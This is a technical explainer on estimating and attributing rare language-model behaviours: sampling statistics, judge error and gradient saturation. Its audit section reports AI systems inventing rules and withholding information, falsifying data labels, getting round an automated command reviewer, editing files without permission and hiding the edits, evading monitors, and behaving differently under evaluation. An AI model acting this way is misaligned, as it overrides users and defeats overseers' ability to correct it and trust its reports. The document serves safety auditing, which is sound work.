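# Explaining and auditing behaviours a language model assigns very low probability

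## What does it mean for a behaviour to be very unlikely?

A large language model is a neural network that takes a piece of text and assigns a probability to every word, or fragment of a word, that could come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT write by drawing one item according to those probabilities, adding it to the text and drawing again. Because the draw is random, the same question can get different answers, and a few of them may be ones the developer tried to train away, such as instructions for a crime. In a well-trained model, such an output can be very rare, appearing in one response in a hundred thousand or fewer. Researchers in AI safety study these outputs because a popular model answers billions of requests, so even rare outputs occur regularly. They call the output or class of outputs they are studying the *target behaviour*, and the model they are auditing the *target model*.

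### From scores to probabilities

Language models work in tokens, which are common words or pieces of words. For each token in its vocabulary the network computes a score called a *logit*, which can be any real number. A function called *softmax* turns the scores z into probabilities. It raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total:

p(i) = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in the *Large Language Models* chapter of their textbook on language processing, give an example with a toy vocabulary of four words that might follow "So long and thanks for". The logits are 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that". Softmax turns these into probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. Only the gaps between logits matter, so adding 5 to all four would leave the probabilities unchanged. Because an exponential is never zero, softmax never gives a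 token zero probability, however absurd or harmful the token would be at that point.

The system then picks a token. *Greedy decoding* always takes the most probable one, so the same prompt always yields the same text. Most deployed systems instead sample at random, so a token with probability 0.08 comes up 8% of the time. A setting called *temperature* controls how much the sampling favours the most probable tokens. The system divides every logit by the temperature before applying softmax, so a low temperature widens the gaps between logits. Greedy decoding is the limit as the temperature approaches 0, which is why people call it "temperature 0". In the textbook's example, a temperature of 0.1 raises the probability of "all" to 0.95 and lowers the probability of "that" to about 4 in 100 million, which the textbook rounds to 0. Lowering the temperature makes unlikely tokens far rarer but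 doesn't rule them out. Ruling them out requires a cut-off such as top-k sampling, which keeps the k highest-scoring tokens and discards the rest.

Jurafsky and Martin warn against ignoring tokens this unlikely, because there are so many of them that together they come up often enough to produce weird sentences. If 40,000 tokens in a vocabulary each have a probability of one in a million, then on average one draw in 25 picks one of them, and a single reply can take hundreds of draws.

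### From tokens to whole responses

The probability of a complete response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed given the prompt and the tokens already written. For a prompt c and a response w₁ … w_n:

P(w₁ … w_n | c) = P(w₁ | c) × P(w₂ | c, w₁) × … × P(w_n | c, w₁ … w_(n−1))

Products of this kind shrink fast. An earlier chapter of the same textbook, *N-gram Language Models* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025), computes the probability of the sentence "I want English food" using a very simple model built from restaurant queries, which looks only one word back. The factors are 0.25, 0.33, 0.0011, 0.5 and 0.68 (the last is for the sentence ending there), and their product is 0.000031, even though the request is perfectly ordinary. Long responses can have similarly low probabilities even under a fluent model. If a response has 100 tokens, each with a probability of 0.9,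 the whole response has a probability of about 0.000027. Nearly every long response has a tiny probability as an exact string, so a tiny probability is no sign that anything strange is going on.

Multiplying hundreds of such factors produces numbers too small for a computer to store, so software adds their logarithms instead. The *log-probability* of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. The restaurant sentence has a log-probability of about −10.4.

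A related scale is the *log-odds*, ln(p/(1−p)), which compares the probability that something happens with the probability that it does not.

| Probability p | Odds | Log-probability, ln p | Log-odds, ln(p/(1−p)) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 to 1 | −0.693 | 0 |
| 0.001 | 1 to 999 | −6.908 | −6.907 |
| 0.000001 | 1 to 999,999 | −13.816 | −13.816 |

From the second row to the third, the probability drops by less than 0.001, while the log-probability and log-odds each drop by about 6.9. This difference matters a great deal for tools that explain an output by tracking changes in its probability, because those changes are tiny near zero. The two logarithmic measures are almost equal for rare events because 1−p is nearly 1, but they differ widely when p is close to 1. At p = 0.999, the log-probability is −0.001 and the log-odds are +6.907.

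Mathematicians also use "logit" for the function ln(p/(1−p)), which gives the log-odds. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Logistic Regression and Text Classification*, explain how the raw score came to share the name: in a classifier with two possible answers, the score is the log-odds of a "yes". With more than two options, a token's log-odds instead equal its logit minus the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials of all the other logits. For the word "that" in the four-word example, the logit is −0.5 and the log-odds are −2.43. It is safest to use "logit" for the raw score and "log-odds" for the function.

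### One string or many

Someone worried about a model giving out dangerous instructions cares about any wording that conveys them. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tested whether Anthropic's Claude models would explain how to make certain dangerous chemicals. For most of their experiments, they measured the probability of one fixed sentence per chemical, which takes little compute because a single pass of the text through the network yields the probability of every token in it. But this measurement misses sentences that give away just as much by naming the same ingredients in a different order. So in a smaller experiment they sampled between 100 and 500 responses to each query and checked each one for a telltale keyword.

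A program or model that labels responses in this way is a *judge*, and each complete response it labels is a *rollout*. The judge's labels define a class of responses, and the probability of the target behaviour is the sum of the probabilities of all responses in that class. This sum can be much larger than any of its terms. For example, a million phrasings with a probability of 10⁻¹² each give the behaviour a probability of one in a million. The sum is also much harder to compute than the probability of a single response, because no one can list all the phrasings.

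The judge's standards are also part of the definition. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) used a judge that scores harmfulness from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and counted a response as harmful at 0.75 or above. If the threshold had been 0.5, every reported rate would have been at least as high, even though the models were the same. A rare behaviour's "true" probability is always its probability according to some judge, and judges make mistakes.

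### Three ways of being rare

Even with the behaviour pinned down, "one in a million" is incomplete until someone says one in a million *what*.

A very unlikely behaviour could be one that few inputs produce. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied small models with greedy decoding, so the only randomness was in the choice of input. In one set-up, the input was a string of random hexadecimal characters, and they estimated how often the model's top choice for the next token was a particular target. Formally, this is the probability that M(x) = t when x is drawn from a distribution D, where M(x) is the model's output and t is the target token. They ran each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs and chose targets with probabilities between one in a billion and one in a hundred thousand.

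Hexadecimal strings illustrate a broader problem, which is that inputs that are rare under one distribution can be common under another. Users change their habits, and attackers search for inputs that trigger the behaviour. The probability of a behaviour depends on both the model and the input distribution, so a low probability gives little reassurance once the distribution changes.

"One in a million" could also describe the share of responses that show the behaviour when many are sampled from one fixed prompt at an ordinary temperature. This is the *per-query rate*, which Angell and colleagues set out to estimate. A model that refuses a request on a single attempt may well comply if the request is repeated thousands of times. They gave five openly available models 313 harmful requests with no jailbreak (special wording designed to get round a model's training). Under greedy decoding, Llama-3.1-8B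 answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. When they drew 10,000 responses to each request, 74% of the requests got at least one harmful response. For Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five by this test, the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%.

Per-query rates are very sensitive to wording. For a request about the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, Angell and colleagues estimated Llama-3.1-8B's rate at about one in eight million. They had another model write 25 plain paraphrases of the request, and for one of these the rate was 0.28, about two million times higher. This was the highest rate among the 25, so a typical paraphrase would presumably raise the rate less. Still, it's hard to see how testing one prompt could show that a behaviour is unlikely across a whole topic.

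The remaining possibility concerns a whole deployment, in which most queries carry next to no risk and a handful carry nearly all of it. Jones and colleagues give an example without any attacker. Developers adapt a model to a job by means of a system prompt, a standing instruction that comes before anything the user types. The team generated 100,000 of these, for assistants with various jobs and personalities, and looked for the few that would make the model choose a power-seeking option in a multiple-choice question. They define three quantities for a deployment of n queries with per-query rates p₁ … p_n:

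- The *worst-query risk* is the largest of the rates.
- The *behaviour frequency* is the share of queries whose rate exceeds a chosen threshold, such as 0.5.
- The *aggregate risk* is the probability that at least one query produces the behaviour when each gets a single response. It equals 1 − (1−p₁)(1−p₂)…(1−p_n).

In the chemical experiments, the aggregate risk was sometimes high even though no single query had a high rate of producing the behaviour, because small chances added up across many queries.

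If p(x) is the per-query rate for input x, the overall probability of the behaviour is the average of p(x) over the inputs people actually send. With greedy decoding, every p(x) is 0 or 1, and the average is Wu and Hilton's probability. With a single fixed prompt, the overall probability is that prompt's per-query rate. Jones and colleagues ask how unevenly p(x) varies around the average, which matters because the same average can describe very different deployments. Suppose a deployment has a million queries. If each has a rate of one in a million, the average is one in a million. If ten queries have a rate of 0.1 and the rest one in a billion, the average is practically the same, but those ten queries account for 99.9% of the risk. A developer could remove most of the risk in the second deployment by finding and blocking those ten prompts, whereas blocking any ten prompts in the first would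 barely reduce it.

### Why rare does not mean safe

In the simplest case, every query has the same failure rate p and outcomes are independent. Over n queries, the expected number of failures is np, and the probability of at least one is 1 − (1−p)ⁿ, which is close to 1 − e^(−np) for small p. At a rate of one in a million, a million queries give one expected failure and a 63% chance of at least one. Angell and colleagues make the same calculation in a footnote but approximate the probability as np, which gives 1. That approximation is accurate only when np is well below 1. The exact figure leaves a 37% chance of seeing no failures, which is large enough to mislead people. With three million queries, the chance of at least one failure rises to 95%.

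A million queries is a small fraction of a popular chatbot's daily traffic. The United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, which summarises research from Harvard, Duke and OpenAI, put ChatGPT's traffic in mid-2025 at about 2.5 billion messages a day, from more than 700 million weekly users. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026) suggests that the traffic has grown since. At 2.5 billion messages a day, a behaviour with a rate of one in a million would appear 2,500 times daily, or about once every 35 seconds, and a behaviour with a rate of one in a billion would appear two or three times a day.

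These figures assume that every message gives the behaviour a chance to occur, which is rarely true. Most requests are for things like help with an email, where a model is not going to give out a chemical recipe. So n should count only the queries on which the behaviour could plausibly arise, which may be thousands of times fewer than the total. But someone who wants the harmful answer can send the same request repeatedly. At a per-query rate of one in 10,000, 10,000 attempts have the same 63% chance of producing it at least once.

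How much a rare failure matters depends on what the failure is. A garbled sentence 2,500 times a day is a minor annoyance. But a single occurrence of the behaviours that most worry safety researchers could be catastrophic, so even a small chance of one over a model's lifetime deserves attention.

### Explaining and measuring

An auditor who suspects a rare behaviour has two jobs, one of which is to explain why the behaviour's probability isn't negligible. Softmax guarantees a probability above zero, but it doesn't explain why that probability is one in a thousand rather than one in a trillion. Angell and colleagues found a gap of about that size between two phrasings of the same demeaning question put to Phi-4, a Microsoft model. The probability was roughly 5 × 10⁻¹² for the original and 1.5 × 10⁻³ for the paraphrase. Something in the wording, the network's internal workings or the training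 data accounts for the difference. *Attribution* means working out how much each such cause contributed.

The other job is to measure how likely the behaviour is. A developer can act on a reliable rate without knowing the cause, for instance by delaying a release. An explanation without a rate can guide a repair but doesn't show whether the repair was worth making. Each job also helps with the other. Knowing what makes a behaviour more likely gives the auditor a way to produce more examples of it, and many methods of explanation need at least one example, which ordinary testing often fails to produce.

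## What does an audit show when it finds no failures?

The simplest way to measure a rare behaviour is to sample many rollouts, label each one with a judge and count the failures. If the behaviour is rare enough, the count is zero. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) reports this problem for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and a version of it trained further to write secure code. The task was to write a function that compares two secret codes in a time that doesn't depend on their contents. The model fails if it writes an ordinary equality test, whose running time can reveal part of the secret. Each model typically produces no failures in 2,000 rollouts. With so few rollouts, the true rates could be one in 5,000 or one in a billion.

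### The highest rate that fits

Zero failures do rule out high rates. If the per-query rate is p and the rollouts are independent, the chance that n of them are all clean is (1−p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which that chance is exactly 5%:

(1−p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

If an audit finds no failures in n rollouts, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. Any higher rate would produce at least one failure in n rollouts more than 95% of the time. After 2,000 clean rollouts, the limit is 0.0015, or about one in 670. The 99% limit is about 4.6/n. If one of the n rollouts fails, the 95% limit rises to about 4.7/n.

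The rate could be far below the limit, so the limit is not a best guess at it. The chance that the rate is below 3/n is not necessarily 95%, because it also depends on what the auditor had reason to believe beforehand.

Lowering the limit on the failure rate to one in a million takes three million rollouts without a failure, and a model whose true rate is below that limit may still not pass. A model with a true rate of one in two million has only a 22% chance of passing, and at one in ten million the chance is 74%. To pass reliably, a model needs a true rate far below the limit.

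Audits that find no failures are also useless for comparing models. If Qwen3-8B and the version with extra training each produce no failures in 2,000 rollouts, both get the same upper limit of 0.0015 on their failure rate, so the results can't show whether the training made the model more secure. The training had helped, but Reichherzer and colleagues needed a few hundred thousand rollouts in total before the two models' 95% intervals stopped overlapping.

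The limit also applies only to what the auditor sampled. If all 2,000 rollouts come from one prompt, it applies to that prompt's per-query failure rate. If they come from 2,000 different prompts, it applies to the average rate over the kind of prompts sampled. That average can be within the 0.0015 limit even if one prompt in a thousand produces a failure every time.

### The price of a precise rate

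Suppose the auditor wants the rate itself. The number of failures in n rollouts averages np, with a standard deviation of √(np(1−p)). Dividing the standard deviation by the average gives the relative error:

√(np(1−p)) / np ≈ 1/√(np)

For rare behaviours, the relative precision of the estimated failure rate depends only on how many failures the auditor expects to see. Estimating the rate with a relative error of 10% requires about 100 failures, which takes about ten million rollouts at p = 0.00001.

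| Per-query rate | Clean rollouts needed to put the 95% limit there | Rollouts needed for a 10% error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 3,000 | 100,000 |
| 0.00001 | 300,000 | 10 million |
| 0.000001 | 3 million | 100 million |

At a fixed precision, measuring a failure rate that is ten times lower takes ten times as many samples. If responses average 300 tokens, the judge has to read three billion tokens to grade ten million responses to a single prompt.

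An auditor who only needs to know the rate to within a factor of two or so can stop at about ten failures. Angell and colleagues point out that ten failures in 10,000 samples, an estimate of 0.001, give a 95% interval starting at 0.00048. The upper end is 0.0018 (their footnote misprints it as a tenth of that). But at a rate of 0.00001, ten failures take a million rollouts, so Angell and colleagues developed an estimator that samples from a deliberately altered model.

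### Asking the same question 10,000 times

Before using that estimator, they sampled more than 15 million responses to their 313 harmful requests from the five models by brute force. The other three models showed the same pattern as Llama-3.1-8B and Olmo-3-7B. The share of requests with at least one harmful answer rose from 1.0% to 27.1% for Phi-4, from 1.6% to 63.9% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 16.6% to 99.5% for Llama-3.2-1B, the smallest of the five.

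These comparisons change both the decoding method and the number of responses, because the low figures come from one greedy response per request and the high ones from repeated random sampling at a temperature of 1. Still, the share of requests with at least one harmful response kept rising with more samples, which a change of decoding method alone wouldn't explain.

After 10,000 samples per request, most requests with harmful-response rates well above one in 10,000 have produced a harmful response, and most with rates well below that have not. Llama-3.1-8B had answered 74.0% of the requests harmfully at least once by then, so roughly three-quarters of them seem to have rates of about one in 10,000 or higher. For each request with no harmful response, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.0003 on the rate, which still allows 300 harmful responses in a million attempts.

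Angell and colleagues also found that the ranking of the models changed with the number of samples. Llama-3.1-8B answered fewer of the requests harmfully than Qwen2.5-7B did with fewer samples, but more after 1,000 samples per request. To see how this can happen, suppose model A has a 50% chance of answering harmfully on 10% of requests and no chance on the rest, while model B has a 0.1% chance on every request. After one sample per request, A has failed on about 5% of requests and B on about 0.1%. After 10,000 samples per request, A has failed on 10% and B on nearly 100%. Which model is safer depends on whether users ask once or keep asking, and a benchmark that takes one sample per request covers only users who ask once.

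### What laboratories report

Large AI developers usually publish a *system card* with a new model, describing the tests they ran on it. In the card for its o1 model, OpenAI (2024) reported a search for deception, meaning that the model knowingly gives false information or leaves out something crucial. The judge was another OpenAI model, GPT-4o, which read both the answers and the *chain of thought*, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. It flagged 180 of 102,443 responses to synthetic prompts, or about 0.17%. (The responses came from o1-preview, an earlier version.)

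The definition of deception affects the rate much more than sampling error, which is only about 7% with 180 flags. In 91 of the flagged cases, the model had invented a rule, such as a ban on giving homework answers, and withheld information to comply with it. OpenAI says of one such case that it wouldn't call it deception as such. Another 46 were relatively harmless. The remaining 43 were made-up facts, often references, where the chain of thought contained signs that the model knew they were made up. Counting only those 43 lowers the rate to 0.04%.

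In the same search, OpenAI found no case in which the model deceived a user for any purpose other than satisfying the request. For 102,443 responses, the upper limit on the rate of such deception is about one in 34,000, provided that GPT-4o would have caught every case.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports several more rates of zero. One comes from a test of how the model reacts when an automatic reviewer blocks a command it tries to run. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to get round the block in 5% of rollouts, mostly by retrying something similar, and in 0.3% it exploited gaps in the reviewer's set-up. Astra never tried to get round the block, which Reichherzer and colleagues quote as 0.0%. OpenAI's account of the test doesn't give the number of rollouts, so readers can't calculate an upper limit on Astra's rate. It would take about 1,000 rollouts without an attempt to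 show that the rate is below 0.3%.

OpenAI gives the sample size for a simulated deployment, which covered 54,218 coding tasks. Its monitor graded misaligned behaviour from 0 to 4, with 4 reserved for actions that form part of a broader misaligned plan. Neither Astra nor Sol received a 4, so for each model the upper limit on the rate of such actions is about one task in 18,000. At that rate, a million tasks would contain about 55 of them. The flags at level 3 or above are more informative. Astra had 34 and Sol had 73, which OpenAI describes as 53% fewer for Astra. If the flags are independent, the 95% interval for the reduction runs from about 30% to about 70%, so Astra very probably did better on this measure, but the size of the difference is uncertain.

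Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, tested Astra on a simulated research task and found that it falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs. Sol had done so in 36 of 100. If Apollo had run Astra only 100 times, it would have had an 84% chance of seeing no falsification. Apollo then ran 20,000 more tests with prompts explaining the harm that false labels would do, and found no falsification. At the earlier rate, those runs would have contained about 34 cases. Finding no failures is far more informative when the auditor knows how many to expect without the change being tested.

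| Behaviour with no observed cases | Sample | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| Misgrading by a version of OpenAI's o4-mini (a result quoted by Reichherzer and colleagues) | 2,800 rollouts | 1 in 930 |
| False labels by Astra after an explanation of the harm | 20,000 runs | 1 in 6,700 |
| Level-4 actions by Astra | 54,218 tasks | 1 in 18,000 |
| Deception by o1-preview for purposes other than satisfying the user | 102,443 responses | 1 in 34,000 |
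| Attempts by Astra to get round the automatic reviewer | not stated | none |

These limits apply only to behaviour under test. At Astra's highest reasoning setting, 50.6% of Apollo's samples included a remark that it might be under evaluation. Because of this and the short testing period, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour weren't substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, more rollouts of the same test only tighten the limit on its failure rate under test, not its failure rate in ordinary use. OpenAI revised the card six days after publishing it to stress that observing no failures does not establish reliability in other settings.

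The lowest rate in these documents comes from real use. The system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes cases in which the model broke a rule and then tried to hide it. In one, it found a way to edit files it had no permission to edit, then made sure the changes wouldn't show up in the project's history. Anthropic's automated monitoring found clear cover-ups by earlier versions of the model in fewer than one in a million transcripts from Claude Code, its programming tool, and none by the final version.

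Anthropic doesn't give the number of transcripts alongside these figures. There must have been more than a million for the earlier versions, since even one case in a smaller number would be a higher rate. There's no way to tell how many there were for the final version. If the monitoring covered a million of its transcripts, the limit is three in a million, which is higher than the rate for the versions it replaced. Showing that the rate is now below one in a million would take about three million transcripts with no cases. The final version may well be better, and Anthropic did change its training with these incidents in mind, but without a sample size, finding no cases adds little evidence of improvement.

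Before letting staff use Mythos Preview as an agent, Anthropic gave a small group 24 hours to test it. The group found no sign of coherent misaligned goals and recommended going ahead. They missed the most worrying behaviour, which emerged only later, in monitored use inside the company. Anthropic partly attributes this to sample size, because many of the worst behaviours are so rare that finding them takes a large number of transcripts. But the tests also included too few of the long working sessions in which the trouble arose, and a larger sample of short sessions wouldn't have fixed that.

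### When the judge is wrong

The calculations so far assume that the judge labels every rollout correctly. A few labelling mistakes hardly affect the result when the behaviour is common, but they can dominate it when the behaviour is rare.

Suppose that one output in a million is harmful, and that the judge catches every harmful output but wrongly flags one harmless output in 10,000. In a million outputs, it will flag the one harmful output and about 100 harmless ones. An auditor who counts every flag as a harmful output will report a rate about 101 times too high. A larger sample doesn't correct this. Ten million outputs would yield about 1,010 flags and a sampling error of about 3%, but about 1,000 of those flags would still be the judge's mistakes.

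In principle the auditor can subtract the mistakes. If the judge catches a share s of harmful outputs and wrongly flags a share f of harmless ones, the flag rate is r = ps + (1−p)f, and solving for the true rate gives

p = (r − f) / (s − f)

But the auditor has to know f very precisely. In the example, r is 0.000101 and f is 0.0001, so a 1% error in f is as large as the rate the auditor is trying to measure. Estimating f to within 1% would take about 100 million outputs known to be harmless. The rule of three also applies to judges, so a judge that makes no mistakes on 10,000 harmless outputs could still wrongly flag 300 in a million.

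OpenAI reports that its deception monitor for o1 was 92% accurate on a small test set, but we can't infer much from that figure about how many of the monitor's 180 flags on the synthetic prompts were right. If the monitor had wrongly flagged 8% of honest responses, it would have produced about 8,200 flags, so its false-flag rate on those prompts must have been at most about 0.18%. But a rate of 0.18% would account for every flag. OpenAI's sorting of the flags into categories is better evidence than the accuracy figure.

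The experiment with 10,000 samples per request is exposed to the same problem, since one false flag is enough to count a request as answered harmfully. A judge that wrongly flags one response in 10,000 would give a safe model a 63% chance of failing on each request. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that their judge, a small language model trained for the job, can err, but they don't give its false-flag rate. If the judge errs equally often on every request, its false-flag rate on Olmo-3-7B's responses can't be much above one in 50,000, because otherwise more than the observed 17.9% of requests would have failed. Mistakes at that rate could explain all of Olmo's failures but only a fraction of Llama-3.1-8B's, which occurred on 74.0% of requests, unless the judge errs much more often on Llama's responses. Angell and colleagues also print one of Llama's flagged answers, which warns that forging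 a passport is illegal and then starts to list the steps.

Human review deals well with false flags. In the example above, someone could read all 101 flagged outputs from a million and find the harmful one. When there are too many flags to read, a second judge can remove some of them. If it wrongly flags one harmless output in 100, and its mistakes are unrelated to the first judge's, it reduces the 100 false flags to about one. But two language models with similar training may well wrongly flag the same harmless text, such as a refusal that repeats the request in detail, and then the second judge removes many fewer false flags. Anthropic combined both methods for Mythos Preview. Its monitors flagged about 1% of the traffic they covered, a second stage discarded some 95% of one monitor's flags, and researchers read about 50 cases a week.

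The later stages can't recover failures that the first judge missed, because they see only the outputs it flagged. If the judge catches half of all failures, the true rate is twice the confirmed rate, and the upper limit after a clean run rises from 3/n to 6/n. Reading a random sample of unflagged outputs is a fair but weak check. A reviewer who reads 1,000 and finds no failures has shown only that the judge misses failures in fewer than about 0.3% of outputs, which doesn't help when the rate in question is one in a million.

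It is more efficient to plant known failures among the outputs and count how many the judge catches. OpenAI did something similar for its level-4 category, which only false alarms and synthetic cases made to test the monitor had ever triggered. The measured catch rate applies to failures that resemble the planted ones. OpenAI also found that Astra could sometimes evade its internal monitors when told to, so the rate may overstate how often the judge would catch a model that is trying to hide what it does.

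## Why do attribution signals vanish near zero and one?

Suppose an auditor finds a harmful answer that begins with the word "Sure", and the model gives that word a probability of one in a million. The auditor wants to know which parts of the prompt make it even that likely. Most attribution tools change something and measure how much the output changes, but a probability this close to zero usually barely changes. The same is true of a probability close to one.

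### Gradients and removals

One of the two basic ways to attribute an output to its inputs is to compute a gradient, the rate at which the output F changes as an input x_i changes very slightly. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, write this as ∂F/∂x_i. For a language model, the inputs are the lists of numbers that represent the prompt's tokens inside the network. One backward pass gives the gradient for all of them.

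The other way is to remove a part, run the model again and record the difference, F(x) − F(x without the part). Removing a part usually means replacing it with something neutral, such as a grey patch in an image or a filler word in a prompt. Researchers can also remove parts of the network itself, for example by setting a neuron's output to zero. Each part needs a separate run, but removing parts of the input doesn't require access to the model's internals.

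Both methods measure a change in one number, the *attributed quantity*. Under *saturation*, this number barely changes when its inputs change, so both methods give scores near zero even to parts that matter. Removal is also limited when the attributed quantity is a small probability. If "Sure" has a probability of one in a million, removing a phrase that helped produce it can lower that probability by at most one in a million.

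### Three derivatives

Let z be the logit of the target token, hold all the other logits fixed, and let S be the sum of their exponentials. Softmax gives

p = e^z / (e^z + S)

Differentiating with respect to z gives the response of the probability:

dp/dz = e^z S / (e^z + S)² = p(1−p)

For the log-probability, the chain rule divides this by p:

d(ln p)/dz = 1−p

The log-odds are z − ln S, so

d(log-odds)/dz = 1

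The probability therefore flattens near both zero and one, the log-probability flattens only near one, and the log-odds never flatten. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, derive the result for probability as part of a formula that also covers the other logits. Raising the logit of a competing token j lowers p at a rate of p × p_j, which is also tiny when p is tiny.

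Suppose a phrase in the prompt raises the target's logit by 2.3. This multiplies the odds by e^2.3, or about 10, whatever the starting probability.

| Starting probability | New probability | Change in probability | Change in log-probability | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 0.00001 | 0.000009 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| 0.5 | 0.91 | 0.41 | 0.6 | 2.3 |
| 0.999999 | 0.9999999 | 0.0000009 | 0.0000009 | 2.3 |

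Multiplying the odds of an answer by ten raises its probability by about 45,000 times as much from 0.5 as from one in a million. An auditor who looks only at changes in probability could easily dismiss a phrase that makes a rare harmful answer ten times more likely. Gradients exaggerate the difference further, because the slope of probability against log-odds, p(1−p), is 250,000 times larger at 0.5 than at one in a million. The gradient uses only the slope at the starting point, whereas the full increase from 0.5 extends into a flatter part of the curve.

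The log-probability barely changes when the probability is near one. Suppose the only alternative to "Sure" is a refusal, with a probability of 0.999999. The phrase that raises the logit of "Sure" by 2.3 also raises its log-probability by about 2.3, but moves the refusal's log-probability only from −0.000001 to −0.00001. An auditor who measures the refusal's log-probability would therefore see almost no effect, even though the refusal's log-odds fall by 2.3.

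### When the shrinking does harm

For one token at one input, the three gradients differ only in length:

∇p = p ∇(ln p) = p(1−p) ∇(log-odds)

They rank the words of the prompt in the same order, and a heatmap scaled to its own largest value would look the same for all three. So shrinking alone is harmless if the computer keeps enough digits, but it may not. The 16-bit number format float16 has no positive values below about 0.00000006, so a gradient multiplied by one in a billion may well become exactly zero.

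The shrinking also causes problems when a tool adds up gradients from several tokens, because each token has its own factor. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, found this problem in tools that trace an answer back to training documents by measuring how well each document's gradient aligns with the answer's. The document's gradient is normally that of its average negative log-probability, the loss that training minimises. Each token's contribution therefore carries a factor of 1−p, so the tokens that the model predicts most confidently count least, even if they state the fact in question.

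The team trained Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, on invented facts, such as a made-up function that always returns the same value, so they knew which documents had taught it each fact. In one test with 50 source documents per fact, a simple gradient tool ranked only 1% of them in its top 50. Using log-odds for the documents' gradients raised this to 35%. Also scoring each document by its ten highest-scoring tokens, instead of all its tokens, raised it to 100%.

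On an outside benchmark, researchers deleted the documents ranked highest by an existing tool, TRAK, then retrained the model. Its accuracy fell by 8% when they used TRAK's usual ranking and by 40% when they used the log-odds version, so the log-odds ranking had found far more of the documents that mattered. These results concern tokens with probabilities near one. A tool that adds up gradients of probabilities would have a similar problem near zero, where the factor that scales the gradient is approximately p.

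### Saturation inside the network

Log-odds are guaranteed to preserve the signal only as far back as the logits. Yu and colleagues prove that the gradient of the log-odds with respect to the logits always has a length between 1 and √2, but they point out that the gradient can still be zero in earlier layers, if small changes there don't affect the logits.

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a minimal example:

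F(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

ReLU, a common building block of neural networks, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A network with ReLUs can compute a function F that rises from 0 to 1 as x rises from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, even though setting x to 0 would lower F to 0. If F is a logit, switching from probability to log-odds doesn't help, because F is already flat before the softmax.

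Removal works in this example, since setting x to 0 lowers F by 1. But it fails when either of two inputs is enough to produce the output. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) show this in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* with a small network that behaves like 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂). When both inputs are 1, setting either one to 0 leaves the output at 1, and both gradients are zero or undefined. The same could happen with a prompt containing two phrases that are each enough to trigger a refusal. Deleting one phrase leaves the refusal just as likely, so a tool that deletes one phrase at a time attributes the refusal to neither.

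Internal saturation also occurs in trained networks. In *Gradients of Counterfactuals* (2016), Sundararajan, Taly and Yan gradually brightened photographs from black and tracked the output of Inception, an image classifier. For most of the 30 photographs they plotted, the probability of the top label had levelled off by 20% brightness. The logits and the activity of intermediate layers also levelled off, so softmax cannot be the only cause.

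The gradients at full brightness could be badly misleading. In a photograph that the classifier labelled "reflex camera" with probability 0.994, most of the pixels highlighted by the gradients were to the left of the camera or above it. Blanking out those areas raised the probability slightly, to 0.997. The team suggested that gradients saturate only after the network has learned a feature well, which would explain why an accurate network can have uninformative gradients.

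### Adding up gradients along a path

The 2017 paper's solution is *integrated gradients*. It starts from a *baseline* x′, an input that stands for the absence of information, such as a black image or a text input made of zeros. It then moves in a straight line to the real input x and averages the gradient along the way:

IG_i(x) = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα

Here α is the fraction of the path covered so far. In practice, a program replaces the integral with a sum over 20 to 300 points.

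For F(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), with a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second. The average gradient is 0.5, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives an attribution of 1, which equals the increase in F. The method also handles the pair of redundant inputs. Both rise together from 0 to 1, and the output responds to each until they reach 0.5, so each gets an attribution of 0.5.

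Integrated gradients thus handles saturation at the input, as long as the output changes somewhere along the path. DeepLIFT, by Shrikumar and colleagues, also handles saturation but takes less computation, because it needs only one backward pass. It compares each neuron's activity with its activity on a reference input. Sundararajan and colleagues object that DeepLIFT can give different attributions for two networks that compute the same function.

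### Two tests from 2020

Hao (2020) set the weights of several LSTMs by hand, so that their workings were known in advance, and tested attribution on them in *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs*. An LSTM is an older kind of network that reads text one symbol at a time and controls its memory with *gates*, which take values between 0 and 1. One network decided whether a string had more a's than b's by counting up for each "a" and down for each "b", so every letter mattered.

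Hao then pushed the gates closer to 1 and applied layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that passes the output score backwards through the network and divides it among the inputs. The test used 1,000 random strings that each began with a stretch containing equal numbers of a's and b's. The resulting heatmap was blank over that stretch in 0.2% of the strings with the gates at 0.982, and in 92.3% with the gates at about 0.99995. The same change raised the network's accuracy from 90.1% to 100%.

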